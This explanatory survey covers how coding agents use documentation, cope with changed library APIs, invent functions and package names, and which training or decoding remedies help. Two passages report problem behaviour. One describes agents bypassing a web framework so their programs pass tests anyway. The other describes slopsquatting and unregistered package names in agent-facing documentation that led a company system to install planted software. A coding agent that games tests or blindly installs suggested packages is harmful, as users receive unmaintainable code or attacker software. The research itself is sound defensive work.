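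Most of the documentation the agents handled was written for or by agents. Instruction files such as `AGENTS.md`, which tell an agent how to work on a project, made up 35.4% of it, and the agents' own plans and notes another 25.1%.

Gao and Chen also recorded what the agents did first after each of 2,034 failures, such as a failed test or an error from a tool. The agents read code in 31.0% of cases, simply tried again in 19.9%, and turned to documentation in 5.4%. Turning to documentation had the highest success rate, but the outcome was known for only 11 of those cases, far too few for a comparison.

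The 1.3% figure doesn't show that agents have little use for API documentation. The study covers only files inside the project's folder, so it misses documentation on websites, and most projects don't contain the manuals of the libraries they use. It also counts docstrings as code. The developers may have been working with familiar libraries, and an agent has little reason to look up a function it already knows.

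In *Code-QA-Bench*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured how much code and documentation each help agents answer questions about ten well-known Python projects. An agent answered each question first without access to the project, then with only the code, and then with both the code and the documentation. To make the code-only version, they removed every docstring, comment and documentation file. GPT-5.4 graded the answers from 0 to 1. The table gives average scores for Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

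| Questions | No access | Code only | Code and documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 based on the documentation | 0.629 | 0.860 | 0.931 |
| 528 answerable from the code | 0.500 | 0.857 | 0.864 |

Even on questions based on the documentation, reading the code added 0.231 and the documentation only another 0.071. All four models gained from the documentation here, by 0.053 to 0.091. On the other questions, documentation made almost no difference, as expected, since Zhang, Qu and colleagues had made sure the code contained the answers. Gemini did slightly worse on those questions with the documentation, perhaps because it spent turns on unhelpful pages.

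These projects are famous, and the models could answer many questions without opening them. The code also kept its function names and type labels, which often reveal what a function does. Answering a question about a project is different from writing a program with it. The results are still good evidence that current models can get much of what documentation contains by reading well-named source code.

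In *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, Arman and Molybog (2026) found a similar pattern when agents had to fix bugs. They had a model write detailed descriptions of 11 source files, then removed the files and asked Gemini 3.5 Flash to rewrite them with the bug fixed. Its programs passed an average of 8% of the tests with only the bug report and 71% with the best descriptions.

The benefit disappeared when the agent could read the source. On 58 tasks from a larger benchmark, Gemini 3.8 Flash fixed 33 bugs with the report alone and 29 when it also had a short description of the file. That difference is small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that the descriptions helped. On another 15 tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro fixed 9 bugs without a description and 4 with a long one. Arman and Molybog think that a full description of a file encourages the agent to rewrite the whole file when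 a small change would do.

Documentation did help when it contained something the code didn't. In one example, a program checked access rules in the order they were listed, but its designers intended rules with a higher priority to come first. The agent had to add a function that followed the intended order. It failed all three times with the code alone and succeeded all three times when the description stated that order. Documentation would help in the same way with a library whose source code shows what a function currently does but not which behavior its makers promise to keep.

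### Results from newer models

The strongest model in both the Cangjie and KOCO-Bench agent tests was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Newer models would probably do better, but the loop still made a large difference for them in results from September 2026. *DatalogBench* (2026) has models write programs in Datalog, a logic language for querying data. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 53.2% of the tasks when it had to answer directly and 83.1% as an agent that could run its code. Claude Opus 5 went from 64.2% to 86.8%.

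These gains of 30 and 23 percentage points are smaller than the 37 points Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained on the Cangjie programming tasks, partly because the newer models started from higher scores. Datalog is decades old, so the models had certainly seen it in training. The 81.94% for Cangjie and the 34.2% for KOCO-Bench are therefore still better measures of how well agents learn something new.

How much an agent reads also depends on its settings. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) tested how well agents use existing libraries. When GPT-5.6 Luna's reasoning effort was raised from low to high, it read 15 of the library's files instead of 2 and solved 84.5% of the tasks instead of 51.4%. The extra reading may not explain the whole improvement, because the model also had more time to reason. With a short prompt that only told it to use the library and write little code, the agent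 never opened the library in 24% of its attempts.

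## Libraries that have changed since the model was trained

A model that knows a library well can write calls to it without reading anything, which becomes a weakness when the library changes. Seaborn, a Python library for statistical charts, has a function called `violinplot` that draws a smooth outline of how a set of values is distributed. A parameter called `bw`, short for bandwidth, used to control the smoothing. Version 0.13.0 deprecated it, meaning that programmers should stop using it, and put `bw_method` and `bw_adjust` in its place. Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025), in *GitChameleon 2.0*, asked GPT-4o mini for a plot with a scaled bandwidth in version 0.13.0, and it wrote the old call:

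```python
sns.violinplot(x='x', y='y', data=data, bw=1.5)          # old
sns.violinplot(x='x', y='y', data=data, bw_adjust=1.5)   # new
```

The two calls are identical up to `bw`. Suppose years of old code in the training data have given `=` a probability of 0.90 at this point and `_adjust` 0.03. The old call is 30 times as likely as the new one, so documentation in the prompt has to shift the odds by more than a factor of 30 to make the new call more likely. For an entirely new function, the most likely alternative is usually less probable, because the model has no older way of calling the function.

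### Prompts that describe the change

*When LLMs Lag Behind* measured how often models follow the prompt when it contradicts what they learned in training. The researchers collected 270 changes to eight Python libraries, all from versions released after December 2023. They chose eleven models whose training data ended before then: GPT-4o mini and ten open models with 1.3 to 34 billion weights.

Each prompt contained a short note on the change, for example that `scipy.histogram` is gone and programs should call `numpy.histogram` instead. The model had to write a program that demonstrates the updated API. In a second condition, the prompt also included the API's full documentation. GPT-5 mini judged whether each program adopted the change at least partly, and the researchers then ran the programs that did. The table gives averages over the eleven models, in percent.

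| Kind of change | Adopts it, note only | Adopts it, with documentation | Adopting programs that run, note only | Adopting programs that run, with documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 removed or deprecated APIs | 59 | 95 | 46 | 77 |
| 128 modified APIs | 77 | 87 | 44 | 58 |
| 97 new APIs | 88 | 97 | 38 | 64 |

Across all three kinds, documentation raised the adoption rate from 74.64% to 92.87% and the share of adopting programs that ran from 42.55% to 66.36%. If programs that ignored the change also count as failures, the success rate rose from about a third to just under 60%. Even this rate overstates success, because the researchers didn't test the programs' results.

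Modified functions were the hardest when the models had documentation, because a model has to change the arguments while the name and most of what it learned about the function in training stay the same. This fits NovelAPIBench's finding that signatures matter most for changed functions. Removed functions are often easier because the replacement may be an old function that the model learned in training, like `numpy.histogram`. Documentation didn't always help. GPT-4o mini wrote 94 running programs for the modified functions with the note alone and 87 with the documentation, though the difference is small enough to be chance.

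One of GPT-4o mini's programs shows how strong an old habit can be. The prompt described `unique_values`, a new function in NumPy 2.0, and the model wrote

```python
unique_values = np.unique(array)
```

It called the older function and used the new function's name for a variable.

The researchers also told the models to reason through the documentation first and then check their programs for old functions and invented arguments. Among programs that adopted the change, this raised the share that ran successfully from 66% to 74%, mostly because of the final check. Of the 781 that still failed, 26.6% had wrong parameters, and 16% relied on behaviour that the function doesn't have, such as returning a different type. In one program, GPT-4o mini called SciPy's new `cubature` function correctly except that it misspelled the integration rule `genz-malik` as `genz-malek`. But 47.9% of the failures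 came from syntax errors and other ordinary mistakes unrelated to the change. Models that program better than these small ones would presumably avoid many of those mistakes.

### Writing for a particular version

Models sometimes need to write code for an old version of a library, because projects often stay on one when an update could break other parts of their code. A project that still uses Seaborn 0.12, for example, needs `bw`. Misra and colleagues wrote 328 tasks for particular versions of 26 Python libraries. Each prompt names the version, and hidden tests run the program with that version. The versions date from 2014 to 2023, so most of the models tested had probably trained on code for them. The tasks therefore test whether a model can choose, from the versions it already knows, the code that fits the one named.

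They also tried two kinds of help. In the first, a search program added three documents to the prompt, though it found only about half of the relevant ones. In the second, a model whose program had failed saw the error from one visible test and tried again. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | Version named in the prompt | With retrieved documentation | With error feedback |
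|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8 | 56.1 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5 | 58.5 | 63.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0 | 56.7 | 61.3 |
| Grok 3 | 48.2 | 54.3 | 67.1 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 43.6 | 52.4 | 61.3 |

Error feedback helped more than documentation for all five models, but some error messages may have revealed the fix. When GPT-4o mini used `bw`, the test returned "bw parameter should not be used. Use bw_method and bw_adjust instead." Real error messages are often less helpful, and a deprecated parameter may cause no error at all. Some repairs worked only on the visible test. After feedback, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 75.9% of the visible tests and 65.9% of the hidden ones, a wider gap than before.

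*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov et al., 2026) tested newer models on 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. In one test, the models had to fill in a call removed from real code written for a known version of the library. Giving them a description of the missing function, with its name blanked out, raised accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. Adding the version number as well made almost no difference. For PyTorch functions that differ between versions, it changed the scores of GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by +1.2, +1.6 and −0.1 points. When the models could reason before answering, the gains from adding the version number were still only 1.7 to 2.8 points.

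A version number can help only if the model has learned which calls belong to which version. Training data mixes code for many versions, and a program file usually doesn't include the version number. The models rarely chose a function that existed only in other versions. More often, they chose the wrong function from the requested version or invented one. Confusion between versions was much clearer in the parameters. When Cipollone and colleagues asked for a function's complete signature in a given version, 4% to 14% of the parameters the models listed belonged to a different version, depending on the model and library.

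### Rust, where a compiler checks every call

In Python, a wrong argument causes an error only when the program reaches the call. In a compiled language such as Rust, the compiler checks the types of all arguments before any of the code runs, so an outdated signature causes an error immediately. But the compiler gives no error if a function keeps its signature and behaves differently, or if a program does something the old way when a better function exists.

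In *RustEvo²*, Liang, Gong and colleagues (2025) created tasks from 588 changes to Rust's standard library and 15 other popular libraries. Each task's description doesn't name the required function, and its tests check that the program uses this function and gives the right results. Ten models, given information about the function in their prompts, solved an average of 65.8% of the tasks for newly available functions, 58.2% for changed signatures and 38.0% for changed behaviour. They solved 40.4% of the tasks for deprecated functions, but there were only about 24 such tasks.

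In GitChameleon, models handled changes in behaviour best, with success rates of 55% to 65% even without error feedback. These changes were also among the least common in the benchmark, and most of the models had probably seen both versions in training. No kind of change seems to be the hardest in every setting.

Liang and colleagues also compared changes from before the models' training cutoffs with changes from after them. The table gives the average percentage of tasks that five models solved.

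| Changes | No information | Information in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 204 from July to October 2023 | 56.1 | 70.9 |
| 220 from September 2024 to January 2025 | 32.5 | 41.4 |

The information improved results by 8.9 points for changes that the models couldn't have seen, compared with 14.8 points for earlier changes. Liang and colleagues suggest that models need some prior knowledge of an API to make good use of information about it. The later tasks may also be harder, since the two sets cover different functions.

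A model can also keep using an old method when the new one was released before its training data ended. In March 2024, Rust 1.77 made the function `first_chunk_mut` generally available. It returns a reference to the first few elements of a sequence as a fixed-size array. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training data ran until April 2024, but when a task needed this function, the model wrote its own version with a length check and an unsafe pointer conversion, without the protection of Rust's usual safety checks. Claude used the new function once the prompt mentioned it. It had probably seen far more examples of the old method, since programmers had only about a month to write code with the new function before the training data ended.

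### Rewarding a model for following update notes

Models might follow update notes better after training on other library changes. In *ReCode*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained two 7-billion-weight models, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder, to convert old code to a new library version. They took real changes from the release notes of libraries such as NumPy and PyTorch, and had GPT-4 write two equivalent programs for each change, one using the old API and one using the new. About 2,000 examples remained after human experts checked the programs. The model was given the update note, the target version and the old program, and had to write the new program.

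They used reinforcement learning, which rewarded a program according to its similarity s to the reference program:

R = 3.5s − 1.5 if the program has valid syntax, and R = −2 if it doesn't.

The similarity ranges from 0 to 1 and depends on how many edits would turn one text into the other. The model also gained or lost one point for the format of its answer. In the Seaborn example, the correct call would earn the full 2 points. The old call has 47 characters and needs 7 more to become the correct one. If the similarity is the share of the longer text that needs no edit, the old call has a similarity of 47/54, or 0.87, and still earns about 1.55 points.

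This small difference can be enough because the training compares eight answers to the same prompt and makes the better ones more likely. Rewarding only exact matches raised Qwen's score on the main test by 1.1 points, compared with 7.4 points for the similarity reward under the same algorithm. With the exact-match reward, when none of the eight answers matches, those with valid syntax all get the same reward, so the model can't learn which was closest.

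The main test was CodeUpdateArena, which uses invented library changes that the models could not have seen. The prompt included the update note, but the models had to write a new program instead of converting an old one. The table also includes HumanEval+, which measures general coding skill. All scores are pass@1 percentages, and the ReCode rows show results for the better of two reinforcement learning algorithms.

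| Model and training | CodeUpdateArena | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, untrained | 67.3 | 84.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 69.4 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, ReCode | 78.7 | 81.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B, untrained | 59.1 | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 53.4 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B, ReCode | 63.6 | 68.9 |

ReCode raised both models' scores on CodeUpdateArena but lowered each one's HumanEval+ score by 2.4 points. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same conversion task harmed general coding much more and made DeepSeek-Coder worse at using updates. After ReCode, Qwen also did slightly better than the 32-billion-weight version without ReCode training, which scored 75.7%.

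In the original CodeUpdateArena study, models with the docstring in the prompt scored below 12%, but that study counted only solutions that needed the changed function. Wu and colleagues seem to have counted every program that passed the tests, so some of their successes may not depend on the update. They also corrected faulty tasks and used a newer Qwen model. Their examples show that the untrained Qwen model sometimes ignored an update in the prompt that the trained model used. Most of the failures after training had other causes, such as getting the physics of a pendulum wrong.

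Training and testing used one change at a time, but a real upgrade often involves several. On 20 additional questions with more than one update, the Qwen model solved 12 after training, compared with 7 before. The difference is only five questions, but it is consistent with the improvement on single changes.

ReCode doesn't teach the model the new APIs, so someone still has to put the right note about them in the prompt. But the model doesn't need retraining for every release, and it can still use the old calls when a project needs them.

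### Unlearning the old calls

Another approach is to make the old call less likely by changing the weights, a technique called machine unlearning. If training only suppresses the old call, however, the model may write something unrelated instead. Tran, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs*, therefore added a second objective that favours the replacement. Their method, CURE, minimises

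L = L_unlearn − λ log σ(a_new − a_old),

where L_unlearn penalises the old call. The values a_new and a_old are the average log-probabilities per token of the code with the new and the old call, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and λ sets the weight of the second part. Suppose that a_new is −0.7 and a_old is −0.2, so the model prefers the old call. With λ = 1, the second part of the loss is 0.97. If training reverses the two values, it falls to 0.47.

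Tran and colleagues used 145 pairs of deprecated functions and their replacements from eight Python libraries. The table shows what StarCoder2-3B, one of their four small models, wrote in the code contexts they used for training. PROD is an earlier unlearning method that only suppresses the old call.

| Method | Old API (%) | Replacement (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 57.4 | 7.2 | 35.4 |
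| PROD | 11.7 | 18.6 | 69.7 |
| CURE with PROD | 4.2 | 51.6 | 44.2 |

On code from projects that had already switched to the new APIs, the four untrained models used the old ones only 4.9% to 10.8% of the time, leaving much less to correct. CURE reduced this further and increased the use of the replacements. Tran and colleagues searched the generated code for function names but didn't run it, so a call counted as a replacement can still have the wrong arguments. On HumanEval, CURE with PROD lowered pass@1 by 1.4 to 2.8 points. StarCoder2-3B lost the most, falling from 18.0% to 15.2%, a sizeable drop for such a weak model.

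A completion that uses neither a deprecated function nor its replacement isn't always a failure. In *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote five completions of the same code, which had to check whether an object was close to its goal. One completion used the deprecated `torch.norm`, one used its replacement `torch.linalg.norm`, and three compared the positions in other ways, for example with `torch.isclose`. Training the model to write only `torch.linalg.norm` would make such alternatives less likely.

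Researchers compared eight unlearning methods on three small models and preferred gradient difference, which trains the model away from the old calls while training it on code it should continue to write. They also found that functions deprecated after a model's training cutoff were considerably harder to unlearn than those deprecated earlier. The newly deprecated functions are the ones a model most needs to unlearn, because it can't have learned about their deprecation from its training data.

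Unlearning is also a poor fit for projects that remain on old versions. A model that no longer writes `bw` is better for Seaborn 0.13 but worse for 0.12. Unlearning makes most sense when everyone who uses the model has moved to the same version, as might happen within one company. Otherwise ReCode has the advantage, since the note in the prompt determines which API the model should use. The two methods haven't been compared directly, and their tests measure different things.

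### Do newer models solve the problem?

The models in *LibEvoBench* include several generations from the same companies. Cipollone and colleagues compared functions that stayed the same in every version they studied to functions that appeared, disappeared or changed their signatures. The table gives average scores, from 0 to 100, across tests of choosing functions and recalling their parameters.

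| Model | Unchanged functions | Changed functions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84.3 | 71.7 | 12.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.8 | 71.6 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7 | 67.5 | 12.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.3 |

The problem is smaller in newer models. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, has about half the gap of GPT-4.1, and later models may well have narrowed it further. Training data that ends later can also include more recent library changes, though none made after it ends.

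But scores on changed functions start to fall even before the training cutoff. GPT-5.5's training data runs until December 2025, later than every library version in the benchmark, yet its scores on these functions still decline towards the newest versions. Among models whose cutoffs fall between the tested versions, scores on changed functions dropped by 4.8 points before the cutoff and by another 8.3 points after it, while scores on unchanged functions stayed flat. Cipollone and colleagues think the decline occurs because programmers had written less code for the newer versions by the time of training. Some of the gap may therefore come from functions that were rare in the training data, and not from confusion between versions.

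Reasoning before answering didn't remove the gap either. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap between unchanged and changed PyTorch functions grew from 5.6 points in the oldest version to 11.5 in the newest without reasoning, and from 4.7 to 10.9 with reasoning.

All these scores are for models working from memory. The newest models would probably do much better with the right documentation, but they have to look it up first. Cipollone and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a web-search tool for 16,444 PyTorch tasks, each of which stated the required version, but the model never used the tool.

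## Errors on unfamiliar frameworks

An outdated call comes from knowledge that used to be correct. A model also makes other kinds of mistakes with a library or framework it has hardly seen. The table shows six of them, using the invented weather-station library `gauge` from the earlier example. Suppose `gauge` can also read live stations, but a program must connect to a station first.

| Error | Example | Result |
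|---|---|---|
| Invented API | `gauge.average("may.txt")` | Python stops because the function doesn't exist |
| Wrong arguments | `gauge.load("may.txt", unit="C")` | Python stops because `load` takes only a path |
| Omitted step | `[r for r in readings if r > 20]` | Python stops because the program never converted the readings to numbers |
| Broken data constraint | `sum(r.value for r in readings)` | Runs, but may add Celsius to Fahrenheit |
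| Wrong order | `station.read()` before `station.connect()` | An error or empty data, depending on the library |
| Avoiding the library | `open("may.txt")` and a hand-written parser | May well give the right answer |

*NovelAPIBench* classifies failures similarly, but each of its tasks centres on one API, so the results provide little evidence about missing steps between multiple calls.

### Invented functions and wrong arguments

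Zhang and colleagues directly measured several of these errors in programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives averages over the three models, in percent. "Supplied" means the prompt included the right documentation, and "Trained" means the model had been through PriCoder's training and the prompt included no documentation.

| Measure | ndonnx, no help | Supplied | Trained | numba-cuda, no help | Supplied | Trained |
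|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library calls to functions that don't exist | 26.27 | 1.58 | 4.32 | 8.28 | 2.38 | 3.21 |
| Calls that violate the signature | 5.11 | 2.56 | 1.80 | 1.04 | 2.60 | 0.79 |
| Required functions that the program uses | 21.12 | 46.87 | 62.15 | 26.05 | 52.56 | 55.67 |
| Programs that call the library at all | 95.50 | 93.83 | 99.35 | 91.80 | 92.58 | 96.99 |

Documentation almost eliminated invented functions on ndonnx. Part of this effect may come from a statement in the prompt that the listed functions were all the model needed. That can't be guaranteed when the documentation is retrieved, because retrieval may miss a function the model needs.

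Documentation helped much less with the other errors. The models still left out about half of the required functions, and on numba-cuda they violated function signatures more often than without it. Perhaps they had previously kept to the few functions they knew, and now tried unfamiliar ones and got the arguments wrong. Training on programs that call the library worked better than documentation for both errors, although the trained models invented slightly more functions.

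A wrong argument doesn't always mean that the model missed the signature. In the ndonnx task where DeepSeek-Coder called `ndonnx.where` with one argument instead of three, its very next line called the same function with all three in the right order:

```python
zero_denominator = ndonnx.where(y == 0)
quotient = ndonnx.where(zero_denominator, fallback, quotient)
```

The model could evidently use the signature, but didn't do so consistently.

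Jiang and colleagues sorted the errors that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B made on KOCO-Bench without any documentation. Calls to functions that don't exist were the largest group, and together with wrong arguments they made up about a third of all failures. In one case, the model had to use a class called `FixedKLController` from a framework for reinforcement learning. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and the model assumed that the class could compute it. In simplified form, it wrote calls like

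```python
kl = controller.compute_abs_kl_divergence(old, new)   # no such method
```

It also invented `compute_kl_divergence`, `compute_full_kl_divergence` and `compute_low_var_kl_divergence`. The names are plausible and consistent with each other, so a reviewer who doesn't know the framework could easily accept them.

More capable models don't necessarily invent fewer library calls. In KOCO-Bench's tasks on model optimisation, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 22.2% of the functions, while its 32-billion-parameter version and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each solved 11.1%. Jiang and colleagues found that the larger models called external libraries more often, and that many of those calls didn't exist or didn't work with the installed version. These tasks include so few functions that the difference may come down to two of them, but the explanation is plausible because a model that knows more libraries has more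 material to guess from.

### Missing steps and calls in the wrong order

Many libraries have rules about what a program must do before or after a call. These rules often don't appear in the signature, and a program that breaks them can still pass its tests. For example, this Java code reads a file correctly but never closes it:

```java
RandomAccessFile f = new RandomAccessFile("file.json", "r");
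int n = f.read(buffer, 0, buffer.length);
// f.close() is missing
```

A short test won't reveal the problem, but a server that runs this code thousands of times can reach its limit on open files.

An early study, *Can LLM Replace Stack Overflow?* (Zhong and Wang, 2024), tested models from 2023 on 1,208 questions about 18 Java APIs, using 41 rules for how to use those APIs. Some rules require a check before a call, such as whether a file already exists. Others require calls in a certain order, or code that handles a possible error. A program extracted the sequence of calls from each answer and compared it with the rules, without running the code.

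GPT-4 broke at least one rule in 62% of its answers, and in 69% of the answers with code that the checker could analyse. GPT-3.5 did so in 63% of its analysable answers. These rates probably overstate how often the models made such mistakes in ordinary use, because Zhong and Wang kept only questions for which an online answer also contained a misuse. They report results by API, not by type of rule, so they give no separate rate for calls in the wrong order.

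When the prompt included one correct example of the same API used for a different task, GPT-3.5's rate fell from 63% to 39% and GPT-4's from 69% to 54%. Writing out the rules in plain English didn't help, and GPT-3.5 still broke them in 65% of its usable answers. *NovelAPIBench* later found that examples also helped newer models more than prose did.

An example can also lead a model to fix one omission and introduce another. Zhong and Wang show an answer in which GPT-3.5 wrote text to a file and closed it but didn't handle possible errors. After seeing a correct example, the model added error handling, and they count the new answer as correct. But the version in their paper no longer closes the file, so the text may stay in the program's memory and never reach the disk.

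Frameworks have more of these unwritten rules because they control when a programmer's code runs. Jiang and colleagues had Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, write whole projects with VeRL, a framework for reinforcement learning. They ran each project, made the smallest possible fix whenever it failed, and ran it again until the training worked. The agent usually got the overall structure right. Most failures came from parts that worked separately but required different data formats or settings, or from code that didn't fit how VeRL runs training. The researchers give no rates for these errors, but the errors were slow to find because each one appeared only after they had fixed the earlier ones.

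### Data in the wrong form

The second-largest group of errors in KOCO-Bench was code that broke a rule about data, such as its format, its range of values or its structure. One example again comes from reinforcement learning. The framework stores `rm_scores` as one score per token of a model's answer and `acc` as a single score for the whole answer. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B treated them as the same kind of quantity. A simplified version of the mistake is

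```python
rm_scores = [0.1, 0.4, 0.2]               # one score per token
acc = 1.0                                 # one score for the whole answer
rewards = [s + acc for s in rm_scores]    # counts acc three times
```

The rewards add up to 3.7, but would add up to only 1.7 if `acc` were counted once. A longer answer would get a higher reward just for its length. Python reports no error because adding two numbers is always legal, and a signature that only lists `rm_scores` and `acc` wouldn't reveal the mistake either.

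Nobody seems to have tested which remedy works best for this type of error. Documentation can prevent it if someone has written down the convention. Running the code helps if the model prints the values and flags any that look wrong, as in the earlier `gauge` example with an average of 70.4 °C. Otherwise, catching the error requires a test that compares the result with a known answer.

### Programs that work around the framework

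In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, 4.5% of the ndonnx programs and 8.2% of the numba-cuda programs never called the unfamiliar library. Documentation hardly changed these rates (6.2% and 7.4%), but training reduced them to 0.7% and 3.0%. A program can also call the library but bypass most of what it does, and these rates don't include such cases.

Antoine Bluchet, a maintainer of the web framework API Platform, found this when testing coding agents on it. API Platform builds on Symfony, a general framework for websites in the language PHP. A programmer describes the data, and API Platform then handles requests, checks the input and formats the answers. As Bluchet (2026), in *Coding agents skip API Platform unless AGENTS.md says what to build*, reports, most agents instead wrote Symfony controllers, which are functions that handle each request by hand. They then switched off API Platform's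 own processing. In outline, the code looked like this:

```php
#[ApiResource(operations: [
    new Post(controller: BookController::class,
        read: false, deserialize: false, validate: false,
        write: false, serialize: false),
])]
```

The agents had found these options by searching the framework's source code, not its documentation. The resulting programs passed the tests, which only sent web requests and did not inspect the code. But anyone maintaining such a program has to maintain hand-written versions of features that the framework already provides.

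In the first tasks, avoiding the framework was partly reasonable because the required data format differed from API Platform's default. Bluchet therefore wrote a task with 281 automatic checks that needs a format the framework supports directly, and compared four kinds of instructions in three runs each. Without instructions, most agents still wrote controllers. With the project's official `AGENTS.md` file, which points to the documentation, agents wrote controllers in two of the three runs. They used the framework as designed when given a new file that began with an instruction to build every endpoint with API Platform, followed by a recipe for each part.

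These are one maintainer's runs with one small model, Claude Haiku, and Bluchet wrote the successful file knowing what the task required. A larger model might have behaved differently. Still, the first attempts show a problem with relying on test scores. Programs that used the framework as designed passed 270 to 278 of the 281 checks, while those that bypassed it passed all of them. Most of the failed checks came from bugs in API Platform itself, which the hand-written controllers avoided. Anyone who chose between the programs by test score, or trained a model on those scores, would have favoured the ones that bypassed the framework.

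Larger studies also suggest that frameworks make programming harder for models. In *Constraint decay* (2026), Dente, Satriani and Papotti gave agents 100 tasks in eight web frameworks, all with the same specification of what the program had to do. According to Bluchet's summary, agents did worse with Django, which has many conventions, than with the minimal framework Flask. In *WebCompass* (2026), four models got their best scores for creating and editing web pages when they used no framework. The study attributes this to less special syntax and fewer build tools that can go wrong. This pattern did not hold for repairing existing pages, perhaps because a framework like React divides the code into clear parts, which makes faults easier to find. A model that avoids a framework may therefore be using the approach most likely to work, even if it isn't what the programmer wanted.

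Models may also replace an unfamiliar library with a popular one. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025), Twist, Harman and colleagues gave eight models 525 Python tasks without naming a library. The models used NumPy in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions don't need it. The main prompt told them to use some external library, which probably encouraged this, but their preferences were similar with other prompts. Each model used only 32 to 39 libraries across all the tasks. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may use a wider range.

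### Requests that the library can't fulfil

Sometimes the right answer is that the library can't do what the programmer wants. *Assessing the Answerability of Queries in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of NetsPresso, a tool for compressing deep learning models. When a user asked for a web page made with NetsPresso, a language model wrote plausible code instead of explaining that NetsPresso has no such function. The equivalent with `gauge` would be answering a request for next week's weather with `gauge.forecast(days=7)`, a function that doesn't exist.

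Researchers tested whether models can recognise in advance when the available APIs can't fulfil a request. Each of the test's 1,016 examples combines a request with three API descriptions from NetsPresso, TorchData or altered versions of pandas and NumPy. The model must decide whether the descriptions are enough to fulfil all of the request, part of it or none of it. To make impossible requests, the researchers replaced the needed API with a similar but useless one, or took a request from a different library. Programmers then checked the labels.

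GPT-3.5 was right 31.2% of the time, and the open models Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B scored 33.0% and 36.9%. Random guessing would score about 33%. Fine-tuning on 6,568 automatically generated examples raised Gemma's score to 46.7%, still below the 48.4% from calling every request impossible, which is the correct answer for 492 of the test examples. Adding one example of each type from the same library to the prompt improved the scores considerably.

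The test measures whether a model recognises an impossible request, not how often it writes code for one. Some requests labelled impossible may be solvable, because a model can know a suitable function that isn't among the three descriptions. All the models are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do much better. The researchers propose checking each request first and generating code only if it passes. With a strict check, a larger share of the programs the model writes are correct, but it also rejects some requests the model could have fulfilled.

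### Invented packages

An invented function usually causes an error, but an invented package can be dangerous. Python and JavaScript programmers install packages from the public registries PyPI and npm, where anyone can upload a package. If a model suggests `pip install some-plausible-name` and no such package exists, the installation fails. But if an attacker notices that models suggest this name and registers it first, the same command installs the attacker's code, and the programmer sees no error. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term "slopsquatting" for this attack, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

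Spracklen and colleagues made the first large measurement of how often models name packages that don't exist, using 16 models from 2023 and 2024. In 576,000 generated samples, an average of 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names. In April 2026, Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models. Their rates ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. The only open model, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.80%, so the large gap between open and commercial models had disappeared, at least for this model. The commercial models had improved only slightly.

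Earlier versions of Churilov's study counted many correct imports as invented packages because the import name differed from the package name. For example, programs load the package `opencv-python` with `import cv2`. Correcting this and checking the names against the live registries lowered every model's measured rate of invented packages by about a fifth.

All five models invented 104 of the same package names, so an attacker could reach users of several companies' models with one package, if the registry allows the name. Such attacks seem rare so far. Only 25 of the 2,282 names that Churilov tracked appeared in the registries within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The list of 104 names was accidentally public for most of that time, but people didn't register them noticeably more often than the others. The models also suggested at least 23 names that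 had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

Checking that a package exists fails as a defence once someone has registered the name. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) combined this check with a program that judges a package by its name and registry entry. Half of the packages they flagged were existing low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects, which an existence check alone would have missed.

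Documentation can contain the same kind of mistake, so an agent that follows it exactly can still install the wrong package. The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026) describes a scan of 8,265 documentation files that websites publish for AI agents. On 120 sites, these files named packages or web domains that nobody had registered. The researchers registered some of them and offered harmless software that reported back when installed. A system at a Fortune 500 company installed it within an hour.

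### Ruling out illegal calls with a specification

Another approach is to prevent a model from writing a call that doesn't exist. Constrained decoding does this by checking every possible next token before the model's software picks one. If p_j is the model's probability for token j, the new probability is

p′_j = m_j p_j / Σ m_k p_k,

where m_j is 1 if the token can still lead to a legal call and 0 if it can't. The model's weights and prompt stay the same.

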